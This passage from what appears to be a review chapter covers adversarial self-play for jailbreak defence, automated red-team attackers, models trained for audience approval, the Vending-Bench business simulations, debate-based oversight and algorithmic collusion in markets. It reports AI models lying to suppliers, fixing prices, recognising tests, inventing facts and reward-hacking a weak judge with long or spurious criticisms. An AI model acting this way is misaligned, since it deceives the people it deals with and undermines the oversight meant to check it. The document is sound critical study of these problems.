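Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One was a version of Llama with its safety training removed. As a control, they trained each model as a defender only, on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first four rows show how often harmful prompts succeeded, so lower is better. In the last two rows, higher is better.

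| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful prompts | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised harmful prompts | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, disguised harmful prompts | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, a set of known jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildJailbreak, benign prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
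| AlpacaEval 2, win rate for helpfulness | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Liu and colleagues report that training against an adapting attacker improved safety by 17.33% over training on fixed attacks. This figure is the average relative change across 11 benchmarks for this one model. More than half of it comes from a single benchmark of undisguised harmful prompts, where a fall in the success rate from 0.3% to zero counts as a 100% improvement. Without that benchmark, the average is about 9%.

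The same calculation gives about 9% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1% for the 7-billion one, nothing for the ordinary Llama model and 14% for the Llama model without safety training. The benefit was more consistent on disguised prompts. On WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, Self-RedTeam beat training on fixed attacks for all five models, but on DAN it did so for only one. The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so that benchmark is not a fully independent test.

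The contest had a clearer effect on the attacker. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender. They also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known types. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used one type 86% of the time, while Self-RedTeam's most common type made up 30% of its attacks. A defender that learns soon makes a repeated trick useless, so the attacker can't keep relying on it as it could against a fixed defender.

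Much of this difference comes from one attacker losing variety rather than the other gaining it. In a separate comparison using the Llama model without safety training, self-play made attacks only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model's.

### The cost to helpfulness

Training only for the game made the 14-billion-parameter model even safer, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Training on fixed attacks alone lowered it to 22.5%, so the contest was not the main cause. Liu and colleagues restored the score by also training the model to imitate ordinary helpful answers it had written. This extra training reduced the safety gain somewhat, and all the Self-RedTeam results above include it.

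The repair was incomplete. The ordinary Llama model's win rate still fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. The largest Qwen model's score fell from 80% to 74% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about things like length and format. The Llama model without safety training became much safer but answered only 81% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, down from 99%.

Hidden reasoning helped some models more than others. Without hidden reasoning or the extra training on helpful answers, the largest Qwen model was safer on most benchmarks and still had a win rate of 37.7%, but the ordinary Llama model answered only 53% of the benign prompts.

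### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof uses a simplified score of −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one.

Suppose the defender is at equilibrium but gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would reduce the defender's score to −1, the lowest possible. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender already scores −1. But the defender could raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, and at an equilibrium it cannot gain by changing its strategy alone, which is a contradiction.

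The proof does not show that training will reach this equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Generative adversarial networks also have an ideal end point, but they often fail to converge. The defender's harmlessness rate in training levelled off near 100%, which Liu and colleagues find encouraging, but that rate only measures success against its own attacker. After training, the five defenders gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. A defender at the theorem's equilibrium would have given none, so training had not reached it.

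The guarantee also depends on the judge, because "safe" means only that the judge scores the answer as safe. If the judge fails to recognise some kind of harm, the attacker is not rewarded for eliciting it and the defender is not penalised for providing it, so further training would not correct the error.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their results do not depend on one particular judge. A model trained with a different judge did better on 8 of 11 measures, although the evaluation still used the original judge. Success rates also fell in tests that used other judges. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned to score well with its own judge, but the judges may all share some mistakes.

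The game in the proof also differs from the one used in training. The proof relies on an attacker that can send one prompt forever and a defender that can refuse everything. To connect the theorem to the real system, Liu and colleagues restrict the attacker to strategies that can still produce benign prompts, and the defender to strategies that do not refuse them. This rules out the defender that refuses everything, so the proof no longer works as written. A similar result might hold if some permitted defender could answer every prompt safely, but whether one exists is a large part of what developers want to know.

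Finally, the game consists of one prompt and one answer, while real attackers can continue a conversation. Self-RedTeam lowered the success rate of a multi-turn attack on the largest model only from 76% to 66%, in a test on 50 harmful requests. The success rates of two single-turn attacks that also adapt to their target fell by a larger proportion, from 22% to 11% and from 17% to 11%. Liu and colleagues compared these results only with the original model, so the tests do not show whether training on fixed attacks would have helped as much.

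### Other ways to train two models together

Three other methods differ from Self-RedTeam in who the players are and whether their interests really conflict.

| Method | Players | Zero-sum? | What developers would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model as attacker and defender | Yes, apart from rewards for format and for keeping the seed's intent | The shared model |
| AdvGame | Separate attacker and defender | No | The defender |
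| WaltzRL | A chat model and an adviser | No, they cooperate | Both models |
| DuoGuard | A prompt generator and a filter | Yes, in its theoretical form | The filter |

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) argues that a zero-sum game gives the attacker the wrong goal. The attacker wins if the defender produces gibberish, because gibberish neither helps with a benign request nor handles a harmful one well. The attacker may then learn to confuse the defender instead of finding dangerous weaknesses. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a benign one, so it earns no reward for making the defender produce gibberish.

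AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks the better one instead of scoring each one. On harmful prompts, it favours answers that offer safe, related information, whereas Self-RedTeam rewards a refusal more than any other harmless answer.

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AdvGame cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts from 69.6% to 8.5%, while Self-RedTeam cut it to 41.1%. Paulus and colleagues also ran three automated attacks on the finished models. These succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original, 23% to 40% against Self-RedTeam and 7% to 25% against AdvGame. The attacks are a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, but unlike the Go experiments, none of them used a new model trained specifically to beat the finished defender.

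The results were less favourable on Llama, which answered 70% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts after AdvGame training, down from 99%. AdvGame still compared well with LifelongSA, a method that trains separate attackers and defenders in alternation. The model trained with LifelongSA let through 0.1% of harmful prompts on the same benchmark but answered only 11% of benign ones.

To see how much the learning attacker mattered, Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen training with an attacker that learned the required format but did not get better at attacking. The success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%, so the adapting attacker had helped, but the scoring and the training procedure mattered more. With a judge that scored answers separately, the rate rose to 30.8%. It rose to 49.5% when the training prompts and answers came from the latest versions of both models instead of a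 running average of recent versions. This fits the game theory result that averages can be stable while the latest strategies keep circling.

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a chat model with an adviser instead of an attacker. In their method, WaltzRL, the chat model drafts an answer and the adviser decides whether it is unsafe or needlessly cautious. If it is either, the adviser suggests changes and the chat model revises the answer. The adviser's main reward is the chat model's score after the revision minus its score before, so both models gain from a better answer.

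WaltzRL, which trains a chat model and an adviser together, cut unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6% and needless refusals on another benchmark from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training only the chat model gave 13.2% unsafe answers and 11.9% needless refusals, while training only the adviser gave 8.1% and 22.4%. Two models can therefore improve each other's results without being rivals. But WaltzRL used a fixed collection of attacks for training, and its tests were also fixed, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker that adapts to it.

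The success rates in these papers are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. For the same Llama model before adversarial training, the papers on WaltzRL, AdvGame and Self-RedTeam report WildJailbreak success rates of 39.0%, 58.6% and 67.5%. Differences in judging and test conditions can therefore exceed the differences between some methods.

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DuoGuard, a method for training a small filter that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. A generator writes new safe and unsafe examples in several languages and is rewarded when the filter mislabels them. As in a generative adversarial network (GAN), the two models are trained on a single objective in opposite directions. An extra term keeps the generator close to its original behaviour but does not change what the filter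 is trained to do.

Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game converges to equilibrium if the extra term has a suitable weight. The proof assumes that each player can choose any probability distribution and gives an exact best response. In practice, they keep adding the examples the filter got wrong to a dataset, and retrain the filter on it from scratch each round. Like the archives in the robot experiments, this keeps old examples in the training. Their filter, with only half a billion parameters, beat larger ones by about 10% on average, but this too was on fixed benchmarks.

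### Automated attackers at AI companies

Developers also use trained attackers on products people use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in Atlas, a web browser in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI told the technology news site ITPro, or said in statements ITPro quoted, that it keeps training new versions of the agent against its best attacker and concentrates on attacks that still work. AlphaStar's league chose opponents in a similar way.

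OpenAI has published little evidence of how much this helped Atlas. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the company showed the updated agent catching an attack, but that a spokesperson would not say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams, according to Fortune (2025). Its stated aim was to find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers could use them, which is a much weaker goal than the safety at equilibrium in Liu and colleagues' theorem.

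In July 2026 OpenAI went further with GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play. *GPT-Red* (2026) presents the attacker as a way to help red teaming keep pace with more capable models, and notes that the latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests. OpenAI used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*.

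*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, an Anthropic system in which Claude both searches for jailbreaks in the company's models and designs better safeguards. If closely related models do both jobs, they may share blind spots, as copies of a Go program did. Outside contests such as Gray Swan's remain useful because people may try attacks that neither model would.

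### The attacker left over

Training a defender this way also produces a capable attacker. Paulus and colleagues let their attacker write ten prompts for each harmful request and counted a success if any of them worked. It succeeded on 56% of requests against the original Qwen model and 34% against the original Llama. This was roughly as good as the established automated attacks, although it did not refine its prompts by trial and error.

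AdvGame's attacker also succeeded against defenders it had not trained against. Its success rates were 41% and 16% against the Qwen and Llama versions of Self-RedTeam, but only about 10% against AdvGame's own defenders. Those defenders had trained against this attacker, so the low figure is weak evidence of how they would fare against an unfamiliar one. Paulus and colleagues call the attacker general-purpose, but all its targets were versions of the two models used in their experiments, so it is unclear how well it would transfer to unrelated models.

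When one model plays both roles, developers cannot release the defender without the attacker. Paulus and colleagues consider this unsafe, because the right prompt could make the defender write attacks. Using one model for both roles can also affect how it attacks. Liu and colleagues found that their ordinary Llama attacker refused about 25% of requests to write attacks, apparently because its safety training carried over into that role. The Qwen attackers almost never refused.

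Liu and colleagues propose three safeguards for their models: instructions to refuse requests that resemble the attacker's training prompts, a separate filter on prompts and answers, and an agreement that users must accept before downloading. The first two can work when a company runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

If the attacker and defender are separate models, developers can release only the defender. Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping trained attackers and their prompts in controlled settings for authorised testing. But they have published the training code, so other groups with enough computing power could train their own attacker.

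Constantin reports that OpenAI kept GPT-Red in-house because it worked too well to release. This limits misuse, but it also prevents outside researchers from using it to test other companies' models or checking how strong it is.

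## Language models competing before a judge, an audience or a market

In red teaming, one model tries to make another do something harmful. In many other contests, a third party picks the winner, as when a customer chooses between two sellers or a jury between two lawyers. A model that learns from those choices gets better at persuading the third party or bringing in money. It could do this by offering a better product or giving a more accurate answer, but also by telling a lie that the customer or jury does not notice.

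### Winning customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The training had four steps:

1. The model reads a source text, which is a product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article.
2. It writes two versions of a sales pitch, campaign speech or social media post, with instructions to stay faithful to the source.
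3. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 people with different biographies. Each of them reads both versions, comments on them and picks one.
4. The model trains on the version that most of them preferred.

In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared trained and untrained models on 1,024 new source texts per task and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked both models' messages equally.

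| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Deceptive messages, before and after training | Inflammatory or unsafe messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | not measured |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% | not measured |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 1.6%, 1.9% |
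| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

In sales, "deceptive" means likely to count as an unfair or deceptive practice. In the other two tasks, it means the message contains a figure not in the source. For example, one post changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The last column counts populist language in speeches and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in posts.

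Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but some of the increases are tiny. The largest was in disinformation, which rose from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, an increase El and Zou report as 188.6%. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13. GPT-4o checked each set of Llama's pitches three times. It flagged 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5% of those written before training and 2.7%, 2.5% and 2.5% of those written afterwards, so almost all of the increase comes from the single 1.8% reading.

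The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described its members only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, training still increased populism and misleading sales pitches on average. But average election disinformation did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to real people. Its sales pitches won 56.2% of 925 choices made by 38 participants, close to the figure for the simulated audience. The test did not measure whether participants preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

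El and Zou attribute the harmful content to competitive pressure, but they trained the model without a rival. The same model wrote both versions of each message, and it learned only which one the audience liked better. They ran no control that separates the effect of competition from that of optimising for approval. One such control would have the audience rate messages one at a time and train the model on the highest-rated ones. Another would train the model on versions picked at random, to show how much of the change comes from the extra training.

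The experiment is therefore evidence that training for approval can make a model more deceptive, which could happen even at a company with no competitors. It does not test Hendrycks's argument that competition selects for deceptive systems. Competition may give companies a stronger reason to train their models this way, but the experiment did not study how companies behave.

The audience also could not catch invented facts, because it saw only the messages, not the source texts. El and Zou note that real users have other knowledge and might penalise fabrications.

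### Rival businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run simulated vending machines. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as possible. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three models behaved with and without rivals. Each model ran a business alone six times, and then all three competed in four arena games. They earned 12% to 27% less in the arena than alone.

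All three lied to suppliers even when they had no rivals. In one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

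Deception therefore did not require competition between sellers, but the lies did exploit competition between suppliers. A supplier that fears losing a customer has reason to match a quote it cannot check.

Collusion, by contrast, requires a rival. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 suggested or entered a price-fixing agreement in each of the six arena games it played. Opus 5.5 considered colluding roughly thirty times and rejected the idea each time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer.

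The models sometimes broke their own cartels. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a contest in which three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and made its drinks the cheapest. Undercutting betrayed the other sellers but was better for customers than keeping the agreement.

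It is unclear whether dishonesty increased the models' earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, but it did so in solo runs, where neither could form a cartel, so giving up collusion cannot explain the whole difference. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in the solo test and never lied.

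The models in these simulations were not trained on the results, so the simulations show how finished models behave in a market but not which traits a market would select. Some models also recognise that the business is not real. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the test, recalled details from the paper about it and interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trick. Models that recognise a simulation may treat its customers differently from real ones.

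Models can also keep prices high without making any agreement. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) simulates five firms, all run by GPT-4, that each decide how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises. In three experiments, the four largest firms, which had 95% of the market, always produced less than they would have at the Nash equilibrium, and prices stayed above the competitive level. The paper interprets this as intentional tacit collusion, partly because the firms made almost perfect investment decisions and so seemed capable of finding the equilibrium. However, five copies of one model might produce less just because they share a tendency to be cautious. It is similarly hard to tell whether pricing algorithms in real markets are colluding.

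Competition between simulated firms can also benefit customers. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a market in which rival agents imitated each other and tried to stand out. Product quality improved overall, although the most successful firms pulled further ahead.

The same survey covers games that reward lying. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. Language models playing it claimed false identities, invented stories and manipulated the group to eliminate rivals. In related games, models could also detect lies, and more advanced models were more persuasive. A player on the hostile team can hardly win without lying, so these games show that models can deceive but provide little evidence of whether they would elsewhere.

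### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that competition could instead help people find the truth. In their method, called debate, two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right.

The argument for debate is that judging a dispute can be much easier than answering the question. Suppose one debater presents a long calculation with a mistake on line 40. The judge may be unable to check the whole calculation but able to check line 40 once the other debater points to it. Since only one debater can win, the other debater gains by exposing a real mistake. If it is easier to expose a lie than to defend it, the best strategy is to tell the truth, and training on the judge's decisions should make the debaters more honest.

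A dishonest debater may be able to make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the faulty step. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a modified form of debate intended to reduce this problem.

The result also depends on what the debaters try to achieve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses debates between a proposer, who defends an answer, and a responder, who disputes it. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and the responder loses every round whatever it says. A responder that minimises only its worst-case loss therefore has no reason to argue well. In the paper's example, debaters with this goal let many mistakes through, while debaters that minimised their regret let few through.

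In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one, while model judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, whereas in El and Zou's experiment more persuasive models were usually more deceptive.

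Two features of such experiments can make debate look better than it is. The first is that the judge cannot read the story being debated. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from passing on evidence. The second is the comparison with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate when researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, but a consultant that can choose its own answer may be more useful.

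Elasky and colleagues removed both features. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairings of debater and judge and scored each judge by giving equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, one of the three gains was only 7 points. In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had read the criticism,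 summarising the critic's opinion instead of verifying it.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further exchanges made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but in this experiment the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what it said.

### Training models to debate

Judging is harder when debaters train on the judge's decisions, because they can learn to exploit the judge's errors. A model is reward hacking when it gets better at earning reward but not at the intended task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can prevent this.

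The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and argue that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

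The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell when it trained without a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. However, the version with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of its training on solving problems, so slower learning could itself have delayed the reward hacking.

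This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited each criticism to 150 words, which fixed the problem but left less room for careful explanation. They think players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

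Debate has also had mixed results with human and model judges who start with false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, one true and one false. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements.

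The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy produced no improvement. Accuracy after debate was still low, since random guessing would have been right half the time. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

Among model judges, accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from about 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of models discuss their verdicts. When a panel's members were all alike, minorities that were right gave up their answer more often than minorities that were wrong corrected theirs. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

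### Whether exposing a lie pays

These contests differ in whether the judge can check a claim and whether a rival gains by exposing a false one.

| Contest | Can the judge check claims? | Does a rival gain by exposing a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to an audience (El and Zou) | No, it sees only the messages | No, nobody can reply |
| Price quotes to suppliers (Andon Labs) | No, other suppliers' prices are hidden | No, the misquoted supplier is not in the conversation |
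| Werewolf (*AI Agent Behavioral Science*) | Partly, by comparing what players say | Yes, if the liar is on the other team |
| Mathematics debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Partly, within the judge's ability | Yes |

Deception most reliably benefited the deceiver in experiments where the answer to both questions was no. The experiments also differ in many other ways, including their models and tasks, so this comparison alone cannot prove that these two features caused the difference.

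Rewarding rivals for exposing falsehoods works only if the judge can check the accusation as well as the original claim. The critic in the mathematics debate gained as much by persuading the judge that a correct solution was wrong as by exposing a real error, and without a word limit it constantly persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

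A rival must also have no better option than exposing the lie. In the mathematics debate, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the players cannot both gain by cooperating. Sellers in a market can all gain by raising prices together at their customers' expense, and a seller in a profitable cartel has little reason to report it. Drexler's proposal is stronger than Brin's in one respect, because rewards are easier to set in a test than in an open market.

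A modified version of El and Zou's experiment could test these explanations. Some audiences would receive the source texts, and some sellers could respond to a competitor's pitch before the audience chose. If deception fell only when the audience could check the sellers' claims, access to evidence would matter more than the presence of a rival.

Even a well-designed debate may not work when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games, each with the same ability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. Oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

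## Observations of rival automated systems in real use

Outside the laboratory, trading programs, pricing software and hacking tools compete for real money and access, among thousands of people and programs that no experimenter chose. Observing them can reveal harm to outsiders, which most experiments leave out. It rarely reveals causes, because companies seldom disclose how their systems work, and nobody can freeze one side and train a new opponent against it, or rerun the same day without one of the competitors.

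### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. Staff of the two US market regulators published the official account that September, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote it at length. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was worth about $50,000. Prices were already volatile that afternoon. The main events, in US Eastern time, were:

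- **2:32 pm:** A mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. At first, other traders bought what it sold, including high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second.
- **2:45:28 pm:** The E-mini had fallen 5.1%. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds.
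- **2:45:33 pm:** Trading resumed, and the price steadied and began to rise.
- **3:08 pm:** The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price.

Each minute, the selling program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, so the program's rule required it to sell faster just as demand was running out.

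The exchange told the Senate Banking Committee that the last part of the fall, a drop of 12.75 points or a little over 1%, took about half a second. During the halt that followed, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them, and trading restarted with an auction. The price recovered immediately, which suggests that it had fallen for lack of buyers at that moment, not because of bad news about companies. The halt did not protect other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

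Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In a later version of the study, they found that the relationship between these traders' buying and the price did not change during the fall, although it did change for slower market makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000.

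The fast programs behaved much as they had on the three previous days, so the crash was not an arms race. The damage came from their interaction with one large, careless order. Tests of each program alone would probably have missed the danger, which supports Hammond and colleagues' argument for studying AI agents in groups. Deliberate deception may also have contributed. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged a trader in 2015 with fraud and manipulation, including the use of spoofing algorithms, which place orders the trader does not intend to carry out.

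### Races between trading firms

Automated trading has helped other investors in some ways. The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early research that found automated trading narrowed the spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell. The dispute is about what firms gain from being a few millionths of a second faster than their rivals.

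When news changes the value of a share, offers at the old price remain open for an instant. Some firms race to accept them while the firms that made them race to cancel. Ordinary trading records omit failed attempts to trade or cancel. To include these, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used 2.2 billion messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. They found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20% of trading volume.

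The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races act as a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or £50 on a £1 million trade. They also estimate that market rules that removed the races would lower the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange, and the 17% is a calculation rather than the result of a trial.

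Firms keep spending on speed because each is worse off if it stops alone. Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year, and faster equipment costs $3 million. Equally fast firms share the money, while a faster firm takes it all. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B does not invest | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not invest** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 7 |
| **A invests** | A 7, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

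This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm earns more by investing, whatever the other does, so both invest and each earns $2 million instead of $5 million. In real markets, according to the review, investors pay for the race through a wider spread.

One remedy is to collect orders over a short interval and execute them together in an auction, so that a tiny lead in speed no longer matters. But exchanges earn money by selling faster access, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) gives this as the reason established exchanges have not adopted such auctions. The same paper cites a model in which a faster exchange widens the spread only when news is frequent compared with ordinary trading, so extra speed need not always hurt investors. On balance, the evidence suggests that automation made trading cheaper, but that the race for the last microseconds, which is real escalation unlike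 the flash crash, offsets some of the benefit.

### Prices that rise together

Sellers can also respond to competition by holding back. If every price cut provokes another, a program that learns from experience may learn to keep prices high because that earns more. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated firms whose pricing programs learned by trial and error and could not communicate. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This retaliation is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, rather than simply failed to learn how to compete. However, they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which would be impractical for most real sellers.

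Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. Profit margins rose only at adopting stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. Better demand forecasting should also have helped stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. But they had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. The pattern also does not prove that any program learned to retaliate.

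Language models can reach high prices without a long period of trial and error. When Sara Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for competing simulated firms in 2024, it quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of its instructions affected how high they went. The language models running the simulated vending machines also openly fixed prices. Anthropic notes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business test, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. A model's stated opinion of collusion is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when collusion is profitable.

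Avoiding escalation in these cases does not make the sellers robust, because high prices last only as long as rivals show the same restraint.

### Faster cyberattacks in 2026

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers used software, originally designed for red teaming, that lets a language model carry out an attack step by step. The NCSC found that such software works faster than people, searches exhaustively, learns immediately from failure and costs little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combined it with cheap open models or bought illicit access to other models. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

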